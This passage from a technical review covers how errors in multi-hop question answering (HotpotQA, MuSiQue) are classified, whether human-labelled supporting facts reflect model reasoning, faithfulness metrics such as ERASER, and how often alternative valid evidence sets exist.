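
1. **Judge error:** the answer contains the right words, but the language model grading it marks it wrong.
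2. **Gave up:** the answer states that the information could not be found.
3. **Reasoning error:** the system retrieved every labelled passage and still answered wrongly.
4. **Missing evidence:** the system never retrieved at least one labelled passage.

They used this list to compare two search agents on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini with the same retriever and the same collection of texts. The new agent also keeps a record of open sub-questions and answers once it has marked them all as settled. Because the retriever is the same, the old agent could also have retrieved any passage that only the new one found.

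One question asks who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The old agent chose William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper but did not publish it, and searched for Nell's wife. The new agent recorded Frederick Douglass as the publisher and found Helen Pitts Douglass.

| Cause | Without the register | With the register |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | 81 | 91 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 |
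| Reasoning error | 52 (9%) | 138 (26%) |
| Missing evidence | 382 (69%) | 234 (44%) |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

The register removed 148 cases of missing evidence but only 18 wrong answers. With a second retriever, missing evidence fell from 383 cases to 274, and reasoning errors rose from 8% to 21% of the failures. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is now checking that the evidence is enough, rather than finding it.

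Part of this shift comes from the sorting rule. If the new agent marks a sub-question as settled while a labelled passage is still missing, the rule counts that as a reasoning error. The old agent has no register, so the same mistake counts as missing evidence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this explains some of the rise in reasoning errors. It must also explain some of the fall in missing evidence, since the rule moves answers from one category to the other. At the extreme, if all 138 reasoning errors also lacked a passage, the new agent would have 372 such failures in these two categories, against the old agent's 382.

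The truth is presumably somewhere in between, because accuracy did rise, from 44.9% to 50.2%, though it rose by only half a percentage point with the second retriever. The sorting is also somewhat noisy, because Wei and colleagues could match only 87.9% of MuSiQue's labelled paragraphs to the text chunks their retriever searches.

A different order of priority can change which error is recorded. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of memory systems, which store facts from earlier conversations for a language model to use later. For each fact that a question requires, a grading model checks whether the system stored it, whether the important details survived, whether the system retrieved it, and whether the model used it properly. The earliest failure counts as the cause. If the system stores "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" as "allergic to peanuts", that is a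 summary failure. Under this order, an agent that stopped searching too early would have a retrieval failure, whereas Wei and colleagues record a reasoning error.

Garg and colleagues compared the grading model's categories for 364 facts with human labels, and the two matched 98.4% of the time. This shows that the model can apply the rule reliably, but not that repairing the earliest failure would have produced a right answer.

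*SupportChain* (2026), which describes a system for small models, offers some support for Wei and colleagues' conclusion without using their order of priority. It reports that for most wrong answers from a single run on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model had all the labelled passages in its input. In one example, the model had a relevant text but took the wrong leader from a passage about a meeting on a different date, answering Gorbachev instead of Pope John Paul II.

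### Failures that may belong to the labels

Because MuSiQue records the sub-questions behind each question, an evaluator can also classify individual steps. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) did this for 6,401 steps in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. GPT-4.1-mini generated the answers, and a separate call to the same model judged whether the passages retrieved up to that step answered the sub-question.

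| Outcome of the step | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: the labelled passage is missing | 1,962 | 30.7% |
| Extraction failure: the labelled passage is there, but the judge doesn't find the fact | 1,749 | 27.3% |
| Fact present | 2,690 | 42.0% |

Mo and colleagues conclude that even a perfect retriever would leave 47% of the failed steps unresolved. The name "extraction failure" suggests that a model can't get a fact out of a passage, but the judge decides only whether the fact is in the text. When Mo and colleagues searched the whole collection for the missing facts, they found that in 97.7% of MuSiQue's extraction failures, no passage stated the fact, including the labelled one. If that is right, a perfect reader would have failed too, and the fault would lie in a label that points to a paragraph without the necessary fact, or in a sub-question that doesn't fit its paragraph.

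The count of 1,749 is also doubtful. A stricter rule, which credits a step with the labelled passage only if the step's own search retrieved it, gives 598 extraction failures, or about 9% of all steps. Under that rule, the labelled passage arrived 3,275 times and the judge found the sub-question answerable 2,677 times. The looser rule behind the table credits about 1,160 more steps with having the passage, but adds only 13 to the number with the fact present. If the judge had had the right passage for those extra steps, it should have found most of them answerable, as it did under the stricter rule. Most of the extra failures therefore seem to come from how the looser rule counts retrieval.

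Some of the remaining 598 are probably the judge's mistakes. The judge disagreed with human readers on 16 of 200 steps, and in 12 of those it missed an answer that the people found. It also worked from sub-questions that a language model had rewritten, because MuSiQue stores many of them in shorthand such as "Learjet 60 ≫ manufacturer". Given the faulty labels, awkward sub-questions and strict judge, there is little clear evidence here against the model's reading.

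Retrieval failures have the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the 3,129 sub-questions whose labelled passage was missing, the judge found 468 answerable from other passages.

The sorting predicted where searching again would help. Mo and colleagues had the system search again at steps that seemed to lack their supporting fact. Where the sorting had recorded a retrieval failure, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the system added three more passages, and by 25.3 points when it picked the best three out of twenty candidates. Where the sorting had recorded an extraction failure, accuracy didn't improve. This is a good argument for using labels to locate errors, because it needs no claim about how the model reasons. An engineer could have skipped the second search for extraction failures without knowing whether the label or the model was at fault.

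### Running the same question with different text

The four groups can't distinguish a model that fails to combine the facts from one that fails to notice them among distractors. Evaluators try to separate these problems by asking the same question under different conditions:

- **No context.** The model sees only the question, so a right answer comes from memory or luck.
- **Labelled facts only.** The model doesn't have to search or ignore anything. A wrong answer points to the reading, the combining, the labels or the grading.
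- **Full context.** The model sees the labelled facts and the distractors together.

Comparing a model's score on the labelled facts alone with its score on no context estimates how much the evidence helps, and comparing it with the score on the full context estimates how much the distractors hurt. Nahid and Rafiei found that GPT-4o's exact match was roughly 20 points higher with the labelled facts alone than with the full context on each of three benchmarks: 64.8 against 44.2 on HotpotQA, 61.4 against 43.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 38.8 against 19.8 on MuSiQue. Using the passages PRISM selected recovered about half of the loss on HotpotQA, 30% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 60% on MuSiQue.

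Nahid and Rafiei found that PRISM sometimes answers correctly with a labelled passage missing, which they attribute to redundant evidence, meaning that the labelled set contains more than the question needs. In these cases it answered 43% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, 24% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 15% on MuSiQue. But Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, with no passages at all, answered 34%, 29% and 10% correctly on the same benchmarks. The models and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but memory could account for a large part of what looks like redundancy.

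*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) used these runs to study smaller models. The researchers took 1,246 MuSiQue questions with two labelled documents each and added 16 distractors to each question. They placed the labelled documents among the first six, the middle six or the last six documents. The scores below are exact match, and the full-context score is averaged over the three placements.

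| Model | Labelled documents only | With 16 distractors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5 | 23.3 | 17.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 37.4 | 21.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.6 | 30.5 | 11.1 |

Ministral's score depended heavily on where the labelled documents appeared. It was 29.7 when both were among the first six, 18.7 when they were in the middle, and 15.0 when they were at the end. Sorting errors by whether the labelled facts were present would group all these failures together, because both documents were always included.

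It is unclear how distractors affect Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step "thinking" mode on. According to the paper's main text, the model matches or beats its labelled-only score despite the distractors, but according to the appendix, it loses accuracy on MuSiQue like the others.

Zhang and colleagues added a fourth run, in which the model receives all eighteen documents and the prompt identifies by number the two that matter. This raised Llama's score by 7 to 11 points, depending on position, which is more than half of what it had lost on average. They conclude that the models failed mostly at finding the evidence, and could combine it once they had it. They caution that narrowing eighteen documents to two may also make combining them easier.

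Given only the labelled documents, the models still got about 60% of the answers wrong. Some of those answers were probably right but in the wrong form, because exact match rejects a full sentence that contains the correct name. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a softer measure would add 8 to 15 points. Without any documents, the models scored close to zero, but most of them replied that the question was unanswerable, so the low scores may reflect caution as well as a lack of knowledge.

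The evaluator could refine the sorting of the ten invented answers by asking the same questions twice more, once with only the labelled passages and once with no text.

| Question | Labelled passages retrieved | Original answer | Labelled passages only | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Right | Right | Right |
| 2, 3 | Both | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 4, 5 | Both | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
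| 6 | Both | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 7 | One | Right | Right | Right |
| 8, 9 | One | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 10 | None | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The model can answer questions 1 and 7 from memory, so they don't test its search or reading. The distractors probably caused the errors on questions 4 and 5, which the model answers correctly once those passages are removed. Questions 8 and 9 look like search failures, because supplying the passages fixes them. Question 10 had looked like one too, but supplying its passages doesn't help. Somebody has to read questions 6 and 10 to find out whether the model can't combine the passages, the labels are incomplete or the grading is too strict. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so a real evaluator would repeat each run before acting on differences of one or two questions.

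### When more searching beats the labelled facts

Evaluators often treat the labelled-only score as an upper limit because they assume no search can do better than finding exactly the right passages. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested this assumption with eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions that need one to four steps.

In one condition, each model received exactly the labelled paragraphs, which the question had been built from. In another, it searched for itself up to five times, writing a partial answer after each search and then either composing a new query or finishing. The models averaged 37.2% with no context, 69.1% with the labelled paragraphs and 80.9% with repeated searching. All eleven scored higher with searching than with the labelled paragraphs.

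Repeated searching also lets a model write more before it answers. Given the labelled paragraphs, GPT-4o wrote an average of ten tokens (word fragments), little more than the answer. So Astaraki and colleagues reran three models with the labelled paragraphs and a prompt to reason step by step.

| Model | Labelled paragraphs, direct answer | Labelled paragraphs, step by step | Repeated searching |
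|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

The new prompt closed around four fifths of the gap, so most of the advantage came from letting the model reason before answering. Searching still led by three or four points. Astaraki and colleagues credit this to evidence arriving in stages, with each search building on the last partial answer. That is plausible, and they note that the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more text in the step-by-step condition than when searching, so length alone doesn't explain the lead. But the searching models also read passages outside the labelled set, and these may have supplied useful background. Giving the model the labelled paragraphs one at a time would separate the two explanations.

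A labelled-only score measures one model with one prompt, and it is not an upper limit on performance. GPT-4o scored 56.3%, so an evaluator who treated that score as the limit would have attributed its failures on almost 44% of the questions to an inability to combine evidence. A change of prompt halved that failure rate. A model can also fail a question when given the labelled paragraphs but answer it by searching. Mistral Large did this on 13.8% of the questions, but its overall gain from searching was 2.7 points because it lost many questions that it had answered from the labelled paragraphs.

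Astaraki and colleagues also sorted the errors made while searching, and the result again depends on the counting rule. In 87.3% of wrong answers, the correct entity or claim was somewhere in the retrieved text. The figure was 58.6% when they counted only cases in which the search had covered every labelled step. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often the model failed to combine what it had retrieved, because the higher one includes searches that found the right name without the evidence connecting it to the question.

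A further comparison used only the questions that each model had got wrong without any text, which removes most of the answers it could have given from memory. The models answered 77.9% of these correctly when the search had covered every labelled step, and 49.2% when it had missed at least one. The labelled steps clearly matter, but the models still answered about half the questions with a step missing, even though a single mention of its key entity or relationship would have counted as covering it. Other passages may have supplied the missing information, or the model may have known that step from memory without being able to answer the whole question.

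## The view that the labels record a person's justification, not the model's reasoning

Using the labels to locate errors requires no claim about how a model reasons, but HotpotQA makes one by treating a correct list of facts as an explanation of the answer. Critics object that the labels record the evidence that convinced a crowd worker, who never saw the model.

*RC-QED* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) based this criticism on a distinction between two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation describes how someone reached a decision, while a justification collects evidence that supports it. A doctor might recognise measles at a glance from the rash, then write down the rash, the fever and the cough as grounds for the diagnosis. These notes are a good justification but a poor description of how the doctor reached the diagnosis. The paper classed HotpotQA's supporting facts as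 justifications. It described a practical advantage of this approach, which is that identifying the facts is a classification task with standard scores. But a system can do well at this task without extracting the relevant information from the sentences or combining it into an argument.

### Asking for the connections between facts

RC-QED therefore also requires a derivation, a series of short statements that lead to the answer. For the question of which record company released the song "Barracuda", labels like HotpotQA's would mark two sentences. The derivation states that "Barracuda" is on the album *Little Queen* and that Portrait Records released *Little Queen*.

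Inoue and colleagues collected derivations for 12,000 items from WikiHop, an earlier multi-hop dataset, and assigned three crowd workers to each item. Each worker read a statement, such as that the Nur reactor is in Algeria, and judged whether the accompanying Wikipedia articles supported it. If so, the worker selected the sentences that justified the statement and cut them down to the steps of the argument. Workers who wrote shorter derivations had a better chance of a bonus.

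Other workers checked a sample and marked a step as missing in 45% of their ratings of three-step derivations. In one derivation, the steps were that Kouvola is in Helsinki, that Helsinki is in the region of Uusimaa, and that Uusimaa borders Kymenlaakso, and the conclusion was that Kouvola is in Kymenlaakso.

The same researchers, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2020), moved the task to HotpotQA's own questions in the published benchmark, *R4C*. It has three reference derivations for each of more than 4,500 questions. Each step is a triple, such as (Andrew Wood, is a member of, Mother Love Bone). That triple comes from a derivation for the Malfunkshun question, and the other four triples in it cover Malfunkshun's genre, Wood's role as its singer, his death shortly before "Apple" came out, and Malfunkshun's place as the forerunner of Mother Love Bone.

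These triples specify what each labelled sentence contributes. They also leave out Mother Love Bone's Seattle origins, which the sentence labels included.

The scoring program compares a system's triples with the references, gives partial credit for similar wording, and lowers precision for irrelevant triples. To see how much work remains once a system has the right facts, Inoue and colleagues gave the labelled sentences to two simple programs. One kept each sentence's main verb with its subject and object, and the other kept every relation an extraction tool could find.

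| F1 | Entities | Relations | Whole triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 81.4 | 70.0 | 75.6 |
| Main verb with subject and object | 62.1 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Every extracted relation | 16.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

Even with perfect supporting facts, the better program scored 20 points below people. The extraction tool recovered about half of the reference triples but also returned many irrelevant ones. The gap supports the claim that deriving is a different task from naming facts, but because both programs are crude, it doesn't indicate how well a current language model would do.

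A system can also choose its answer some other way and then write a derivation. A correct derivation shows that the system can state how the facts connect, which a list of sentences does not show, but the derivation is still a justification. RC-QED described derivations as introspective explanations, and the 2020 paper dropped that passage.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

RC-QED's baseline model produced an explanation with the opposite fault. The model weighs chains of words that link names in the articles, so Inoue and colleagues could see which chain had the most weight. In one case, the model correctly chose "Hands Up" as the single that followed "Bumped", and the chain with the most weight was a comma between the two titles in a list of singles. The comma was a useful clue, but few readers would accept it as a reason.

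*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. If the weights reflect what the model used, the comma is a faithful explanation but not a plausible one.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge wrongly takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, the mistake has legal consequences, and a convincing explanation makes it worse.

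They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human labels. People can't mark the correct explanation of a model's behaviour, because if they understood the model that well they wouldn't need an explanation. Human labels also describe what a model should have done, whereas an explanation method has to work on wrong answers too. This second argument applies to supporting facts. When a model gets a question wrong, an accurate report of what misled it may have to name a distractor, and supporting-fact F1 would penalize that.

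### Two scores based on removing text

ERASER, a benchmark introduced by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), scores agreement with human marks separately from faithfulness. It brings together seven datasets in which people have marked the text that supports each answer, including film reviews, fact-checking and reading comprehension. Its faithfulness scores start from the text that a model or an explanation method picks out, whether or not it matches the human marks. Let $x$ be the full text, $r$ the selected part, and $m(x)_j$ the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer $j$ after reading $x$. Then

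$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the selected text is removed, so a high value suggests the text mattered. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only the selected text remains. Despite the name, a low sufficiency value is better, because it means the selected text was enough to maintain that confidence.

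One MuSiQue question asks who succeeded the first President of Namibia, and the answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Three hypothetical models could each choose Pohamba from a list of five names and name exactly the labelled paragraphs, even if one used those paragraphs, another had memorized the answer in training, and the third relied on a distractor that calls Pohamba Namibia's second president.

| What the model relies on | Confidence, full text | Labelled paragraphs removed | Labelled paragraphs only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
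|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled paragraphs | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| The distractor | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

All three models have a supporting-fact F1 of 100. The model that relies on memory also has a perfect sufficiency score, because its confidence stays high whatever text it is given, so only its low comprehensiveness score reveals the problem. The model that relies on the distractor scores badly on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

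DeYoung and colleagues found milder versions of this split in real models. They ranked the words in each text by several methods, including attention, the weights a network gives to words, and LIME, which repeatedly alters the text and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. In the table below, agreement measures, from 0 to 1, how highly each method ranks the words that people marked. Comprehensiveness is averaged over several amounts of removed text.

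| Dataset | Agreement, attention | Agreement, LIME | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

On the first two datasets, the words attention picked matched people's choices better, but removing LIME's words lowered the model's confidence more. On the other two, LIME scored higher on both measures, so the method that agrees better with people can also be the one that finds the more influential words. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, attention scored 0.525 for agreement, against 0.073 for LIME, but only 0.010 for comprehensiveness. This is weak evidence, though, because the model answered poorly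 and removing the words picked by any method barely changed its confidence.

One way around the problem is to have one model select text and a second model answer from that text alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat such systems as faithful by construction. Unlike HotpotQA's baseline, these systems can't draw answers from unselected text, but the second model may still have remembered the answer instead of combining the selected facts. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any claim of built-in interpretability as unproven until someone tests it.

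### Whether models rely on the "right" information

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, tested what five BERT-family language models relied on to answer reading questions. They used comparison questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the passages cut down to the labelled sentences, and questions from another dataset that require working out whom a pronoun refers to.

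They first edited each question or text so that the right answer changed. For example, "Which film came out earlier?" became "Which film came out later?" For the pronoun questions, they inserted new sentences. In one text, the composer Górecki mentions an aunt in Auschwitz, and the new sentences give a nephew named Mike Wazowski an aunt there instead. The largest model's F1 fell only from 99.4 to 98.9 on comparisons, but from 92.0 to 70.7 on pronouns. The other four models scored about 51 or lower on pronouns after the change.

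When Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested models on comparison words that were absent from the training questions, the largest model's F1 fell to 77.2, although it was still given exactly the labelled sentences. They concluded that the models, which had seemed to handle comparisons well, had learned particular words instead of the general idea of comparison.

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* also measured which words influenced the models' answers, but the results depended on the method. A model passed a comparison question if it answered both versions correctly and gave significantly more weight to the words that express the comparison. When influence was measured by hiding words, the largest model passed 67% of comparison questions and the smallest passed 16%. When it was measured with the network's gradients, the largest passed 34% and the smallest 86%. The paper gives good evidence that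 the models' skills were narrow, but because the two methods disagree, it can't show which words the models relied on.

Recent work on larger models finds that human marks partly match the text an answer depends on. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers built from language models, which assign a probability to each answer option without writing any text. They deleted each sentence or table row in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell, which applies ERASER's comprehensiveness measure to one unit at a time. They also trained a second method, Jevidence, to predict those falls from the model's attention. For 20 of 24 models, Jevidence ranked a human-marked unit first more often than direct deletion did, on 3,279 questions from seven datasets including HotpotQA.

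The two methods performed about equally when a single unit could change the model's prediction substantially. Deletion did worse when the text repeated the evidence, when unmarked units also contained it, or when the model answered without relying on the context. Only the last case shows that the model ignored the marked text. In the others, the model may have used that text but still had the same evidence elsewhere after the deletion. Cheng and colleagues were looking for evidence relevant to the question, so they count closer agreement with people as success. If the goal is instead to find what influenced the model's prediction, closer agreement could mean that the method is no longer measuring that influence.

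*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), tests passages one at a time and counts a passage as useful to a particular model if the model answers better with it than with no passage. On two of the datasets, only about half of the human-marked passages were useful, and each model did best with the passages that were useful to it. Human-marked passages were often the second-best choice. The definition is strict, because a passage can't improve the answer to a question the model already answers correctly, and a passage containing half of a two-step argument may not help on its own.

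The most direct evidence of a conflict comes from hate-speech detection. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports that agreement with human marks correlated at −0.28 with comprehensiveness and 0.57 with sufficiency. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so explanations that agreed more with the human marks tended to do worse on both of ERASER's scores. The correlation with comprehensiveness is weak, however, and what people find offensive in a sentence may differ more from a model's cues than the facts behind a Wikipedia question do.

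### What a justification is good for

A person who asks for the capital of Germany mainly wants to know whether "Berlin" is right. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that answers from memory and then cites a document that supports the answer. The citation is unfaithful, but the reader can still use the document to check that Berlin is the capital. This is the best reply to the critics, and it needs no assumptions about the model. On this view, a correct set of supporting facts is useful even if the model chose them after answering, just as a footnote is useful even if the writer added it later.

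Evidence can be even more useful when the answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that their method often picked out evidence for the right answer when the model had chosen a wrong one. Such evidence doesn't explain the model's choice, but a reader who compares it with the model's answer can catch the mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness to a reader is worth measuring, as long as nobody mistakes it for faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the content-word highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights would misreport what the model relied on. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that models deserve credit for producing good reasons but not for identifying the source of a decision.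 It notes that people also give convincing reasons for choices that experimenters have secretly altered.

A justification is most valuable when the reader can check it, and one that points to sentences in a text has that advantage. Persuasive prose is riskier. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) counts justification and persuasion among the purposes of human explanations, but treats pursuing plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was right.

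Checking one answer also gives little assurance about the next. Suppose an editor corrects the Namibia text to name a different successor. The invented model that used the labelled paragraphs would probably change its answer, while the one that relied on memory might still choose Pohamba. Both models gave the same supporting facts, so a reader could not have predicted this difference from them.

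## Is the labelled set the only one that would do?

Two models can also give different justifications for the same answer and both be right. An evaluator who compares both with a single labelled set will mark at least one of them down. If naming the right facts explains the answer, a model with an equally good explanation gets no credit for it. If the labels are for locating errors, the evaluator may record a passage as missing when the system had all it needed. Alternative justifications fit best with the view that the labels record one person's reasons.

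### One claim, two minimal sets

The clearest small example comes from claim verification, where a system decides whether some evidence supports a claim. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, describe a claim with three pieces of evidence, of which {e1, e2} and {e2, e3} each give full support. Suppose the claim is that the author of *Emma* was born in Hampshire:

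- e1: Jane Austen was born in the Hampshire village of Steventon.
- e2: Jane Austen wrote *Emma*.
- e3: Jane Austen was a native of Hampshire.

{e1, e2} and {e2, e3} are both minimal sets. Only e2 is in both, so only e2 is necessary. Either e1 or e3 can replace the other. A labeller who marks {e1, e2} has given a sound justification, even though e1 is not necessary.

Whether a fact is necessary also depends on what else is in the context. Let $\mathcal{M}(C)$ be the collection of minimal sets in a context $C$, and let $N(C)$ be the facts that belong to all of them. Now add some statements to make a larger context $C'$. Whether a set is sufficient depends only on the statements in it, so every old minimal set is still minimal, and some new ones may appear. Therefore

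$$\mathcal{M}(C) \subseteq \mathcal{M}(C') \quad \Rightarrow \quad N(C') \subseteq N(C).$$

When extra statements can't undo a conclusion, adding text can make a necessary fact unnecessary, but it can't make an unnecessary fact necessary. Benchmark makers often label first and add text later, as HotpotQA's did with its distractors, so a labelled fact may no longer be necessary in the final context. Other researchers then enlarge the context much further. A MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs, but *ConRAG* searches a pool of about 26,300 documents for the evidence. A paragraph with no substitute among the 20 may have several in the pool.

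### How small a set answers HotpotQA's showcase question

The labelled set for the Malfunkshun question has five sentences, but three of them seemed to be enough to answer it. The exact number needed depends on how strictly a reader interprets "follows from".

A lenient reader can answer the question from sentences 1 and 2 alone. It asks for the former band of a Mother Love Bone member who died. Sentence 1 names Malfunkshun, and sentence 2 reports that its lead singer, Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone", died in 1990, which makes him the only candidate. Both sentences come from the same paragraph, so this reader doesn't need the other paragraph, even though the question is a showcase example of multi-hop reasoning.

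A stricter reader also wants to confirm that Wood died just before the release of "Apple", which requires sentence 7. That sentence calls him only "Wood", so a still stricter reader might want sentence 6, in the same paragraph, for his full name. Sentence 7 also refers only to "the band", which is named in sentence 4.

| What the reader insists on | Minimal set | F1 against the labelled set |
|---|---|---|
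| An answer that fits the question's description | 1, 2 | 0.57 |
| Confirmation of every part of the description | 1, 2, 7 | 0.75 |
| Also the full name behind "Wood" | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 0.89 |
| Also the name behind "the band" | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1.00 |

The worker's choice is minimal by the strictest of these standards. That standard is probably stricter than the task requires, because each HotpotQA label includes the paragraph's title, here "Mother Love Bone". But the instruction to mark the sentences that determine the answer doesn't specify which standard to use.

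Each standard gives one minimal set, and each set contains the one before it. This differs from the Austen example, where two sets are equally good by the same standard. A distractor could create the Austen problem here too. If the search program had fetched a paragraph about Wood that mentioned both his time in Malfunkshun and his death days before "Apple" was due, that paragraph would be enough to answer the question, and none of the five labelled sentences would be necessary.

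### How far annotators agree

In the human baseline described earlier, HotpotQA's workers agreed less on the facts than on the answers. The agreement figures compare the original worker with whichever new worker came closest. *HotpotQA* also reports a more generous figure, for the closest pair among all the workers.

| | Answers, exact match | Answers, F1 | Supporting facts, exact match | Supporting facts, F1 |
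|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original worker and closest new worker | 83.60 | 91.40 | 61.50 | 90.04 |
| Closest pair among all workers | 96.80 | 98.77 | 87.40 | 97.56 |

In the first row, the scores for answers and supporting facts differ by 22 points on exact match but by just over 1 point on F1. A predicted set identical to the labelled set gets an F1 of 100, so the other 38.5% of questions must average about 74 for the overall F1 to be 90. Sentences 1, 2 and 7 would get about that score against the five labelled sentences in the Malfunkshun question.

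On 12.6% of the questions, no two workers marked the same set, whereas on only 3.2% did no two workers give the same answer. Both figures understate disagreement, because they count a question as agreed if any two workers match. They also don't show why the sets differed. One worker may have added background that another left out, or the two may have found different routes to the answer. Clearer instructions could fix the first problem but not the second, because the text itself supports more than one route.

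### What audits of the labels found

An audit can fault a labelled set because its facts don't support the answer, or because they do but other facts in the context support it equally well.

*ConRAG* checked for the first kind while turning MuSiQue into a test of how two things are connected. It treats each question as a chain of names, such as Jean Hengen, the Catholic Church, Martin Luther, Wittenberg and Saxony-Anhalt, and a labelled document should support each link. Of 2,066 MuSiQue questions, 312 (15%) had at least one link that no document supported. The same was true of 95 of 6,785 questions (1.4%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

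The check only looks for names, so it is weaker than "supported" suggests. A link fails if the words of a name are missing from the relevant document, even if the document uses another name for the same person, and it can pass when the document mentions both names without stating how they are connected. Some failures also come from the conversion, in which GPT-4o-mini picked out the starting name for some questions. In a sample of 100, it chose wrongly 8 times. The starting name was missing from every labelled document in 163 questions, and some of those are probably the model's mistakes.

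The stronger evidence is the 186 questions in which an intermediate name did not appear in both documents it was meant to connect, since those names come directly from MuSiQue. Mo and colleagues also found sub-questions whose labelled paragraph didn't seem to contain the answer. The two checks use different methods, so a minority of MuSiQue's labelled sets are probably insufficient. An insufficient set can't be one of the minimal sets, so it can't be the only one.

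For the second kind of fault, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, reviewed answers from language agents that search, read and then cite their evidence. They trained the agents in four ways and scored them by joint exact match, which requires the right answer and the exact labelled set. For each training method and benchmark, they took 120 outputs that had the right answer but did not cite the exact labelled set. Reviewers judged that the cited passages formed a complete chain to the answer in 9% to 28% of these outputs.

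Those percentages apply only to the outputs that failed on evidence alone, which were 16% to 20% of all outputs. The last column below counts valid chains as correct at the rate the reviewers found.

| Benchmark | Training method | Joint exact match | Right answer, unmatched evidence | Of those, valid chain | Joint exact match with valid chains credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | CM-RL | 51.8 | 18.7 | 15.0% | 54.6 |
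| HotpotQA | AM-CF | 52.5 | 19.6 | 14.2% | 55.3 |
| HotpotQA | C3 | 55.8 | 17.8 | 27.5% | 60.7 |
| HotpotQA | PCCC-RL | 56.7 | 16.1 | 25.0% | 60.7 |
| MuSiQue | CM-RL | 31.0 | 18.6 | 9.2% | 32.7 |
| MuSiQue | AM-CF | 33.0 | 18.2 | 17.5% | 36.2 |
| MuSiQue | C3 | 35.9 | 18.5 | 17.5% | 39.2 |
| MuSiQue | PCCC-RL | 36.8 | 17.6 | 22.5% | 40.8 |

Scoring against the labels alone lowers each agent's score by 2 to 5 points, depending on the agent. PCCC-RL, the paper's own method, leads C3 by 0.9 points on HotpotQA, but the lead disappears when other valid chains also count. On MuSiQue the lead grows from 0.9 to 1.6. With only 120 outputs per row, the corrections are uncertain by more than half a point, so the table isn't enough to tell which method is better, but it does show that incomplete labels can decide a close comparison. Meng and colleagues accept that a gap of a point or two partly reflects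 how much the annotations cover.

The review may overstate the number of alternative justifications. About a quarter of the unmatched outputs cited the whole labelled set plus something extra. These lists contain a complete chain, and if the reviewers passed some of them, the count includes padded versions of the labelled set.

The same paper counts the questions in each benchmark that have a redundant route, meaning a second chain that could replace the first. It finds one in 2,818 of HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions (38%), 459 of MuSiQue's 2,417 (19%) and 5,724 of 2WikiMultiHopQA's 12,576 (46%). MuSiQue's lower figure makes sense because its makers filtered out questions with hops that a model could skip. If these counts are right, alternative routes are too common in HotpotQA to assume a labelled fact is necessary without testing it.

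### Scoring against several sets

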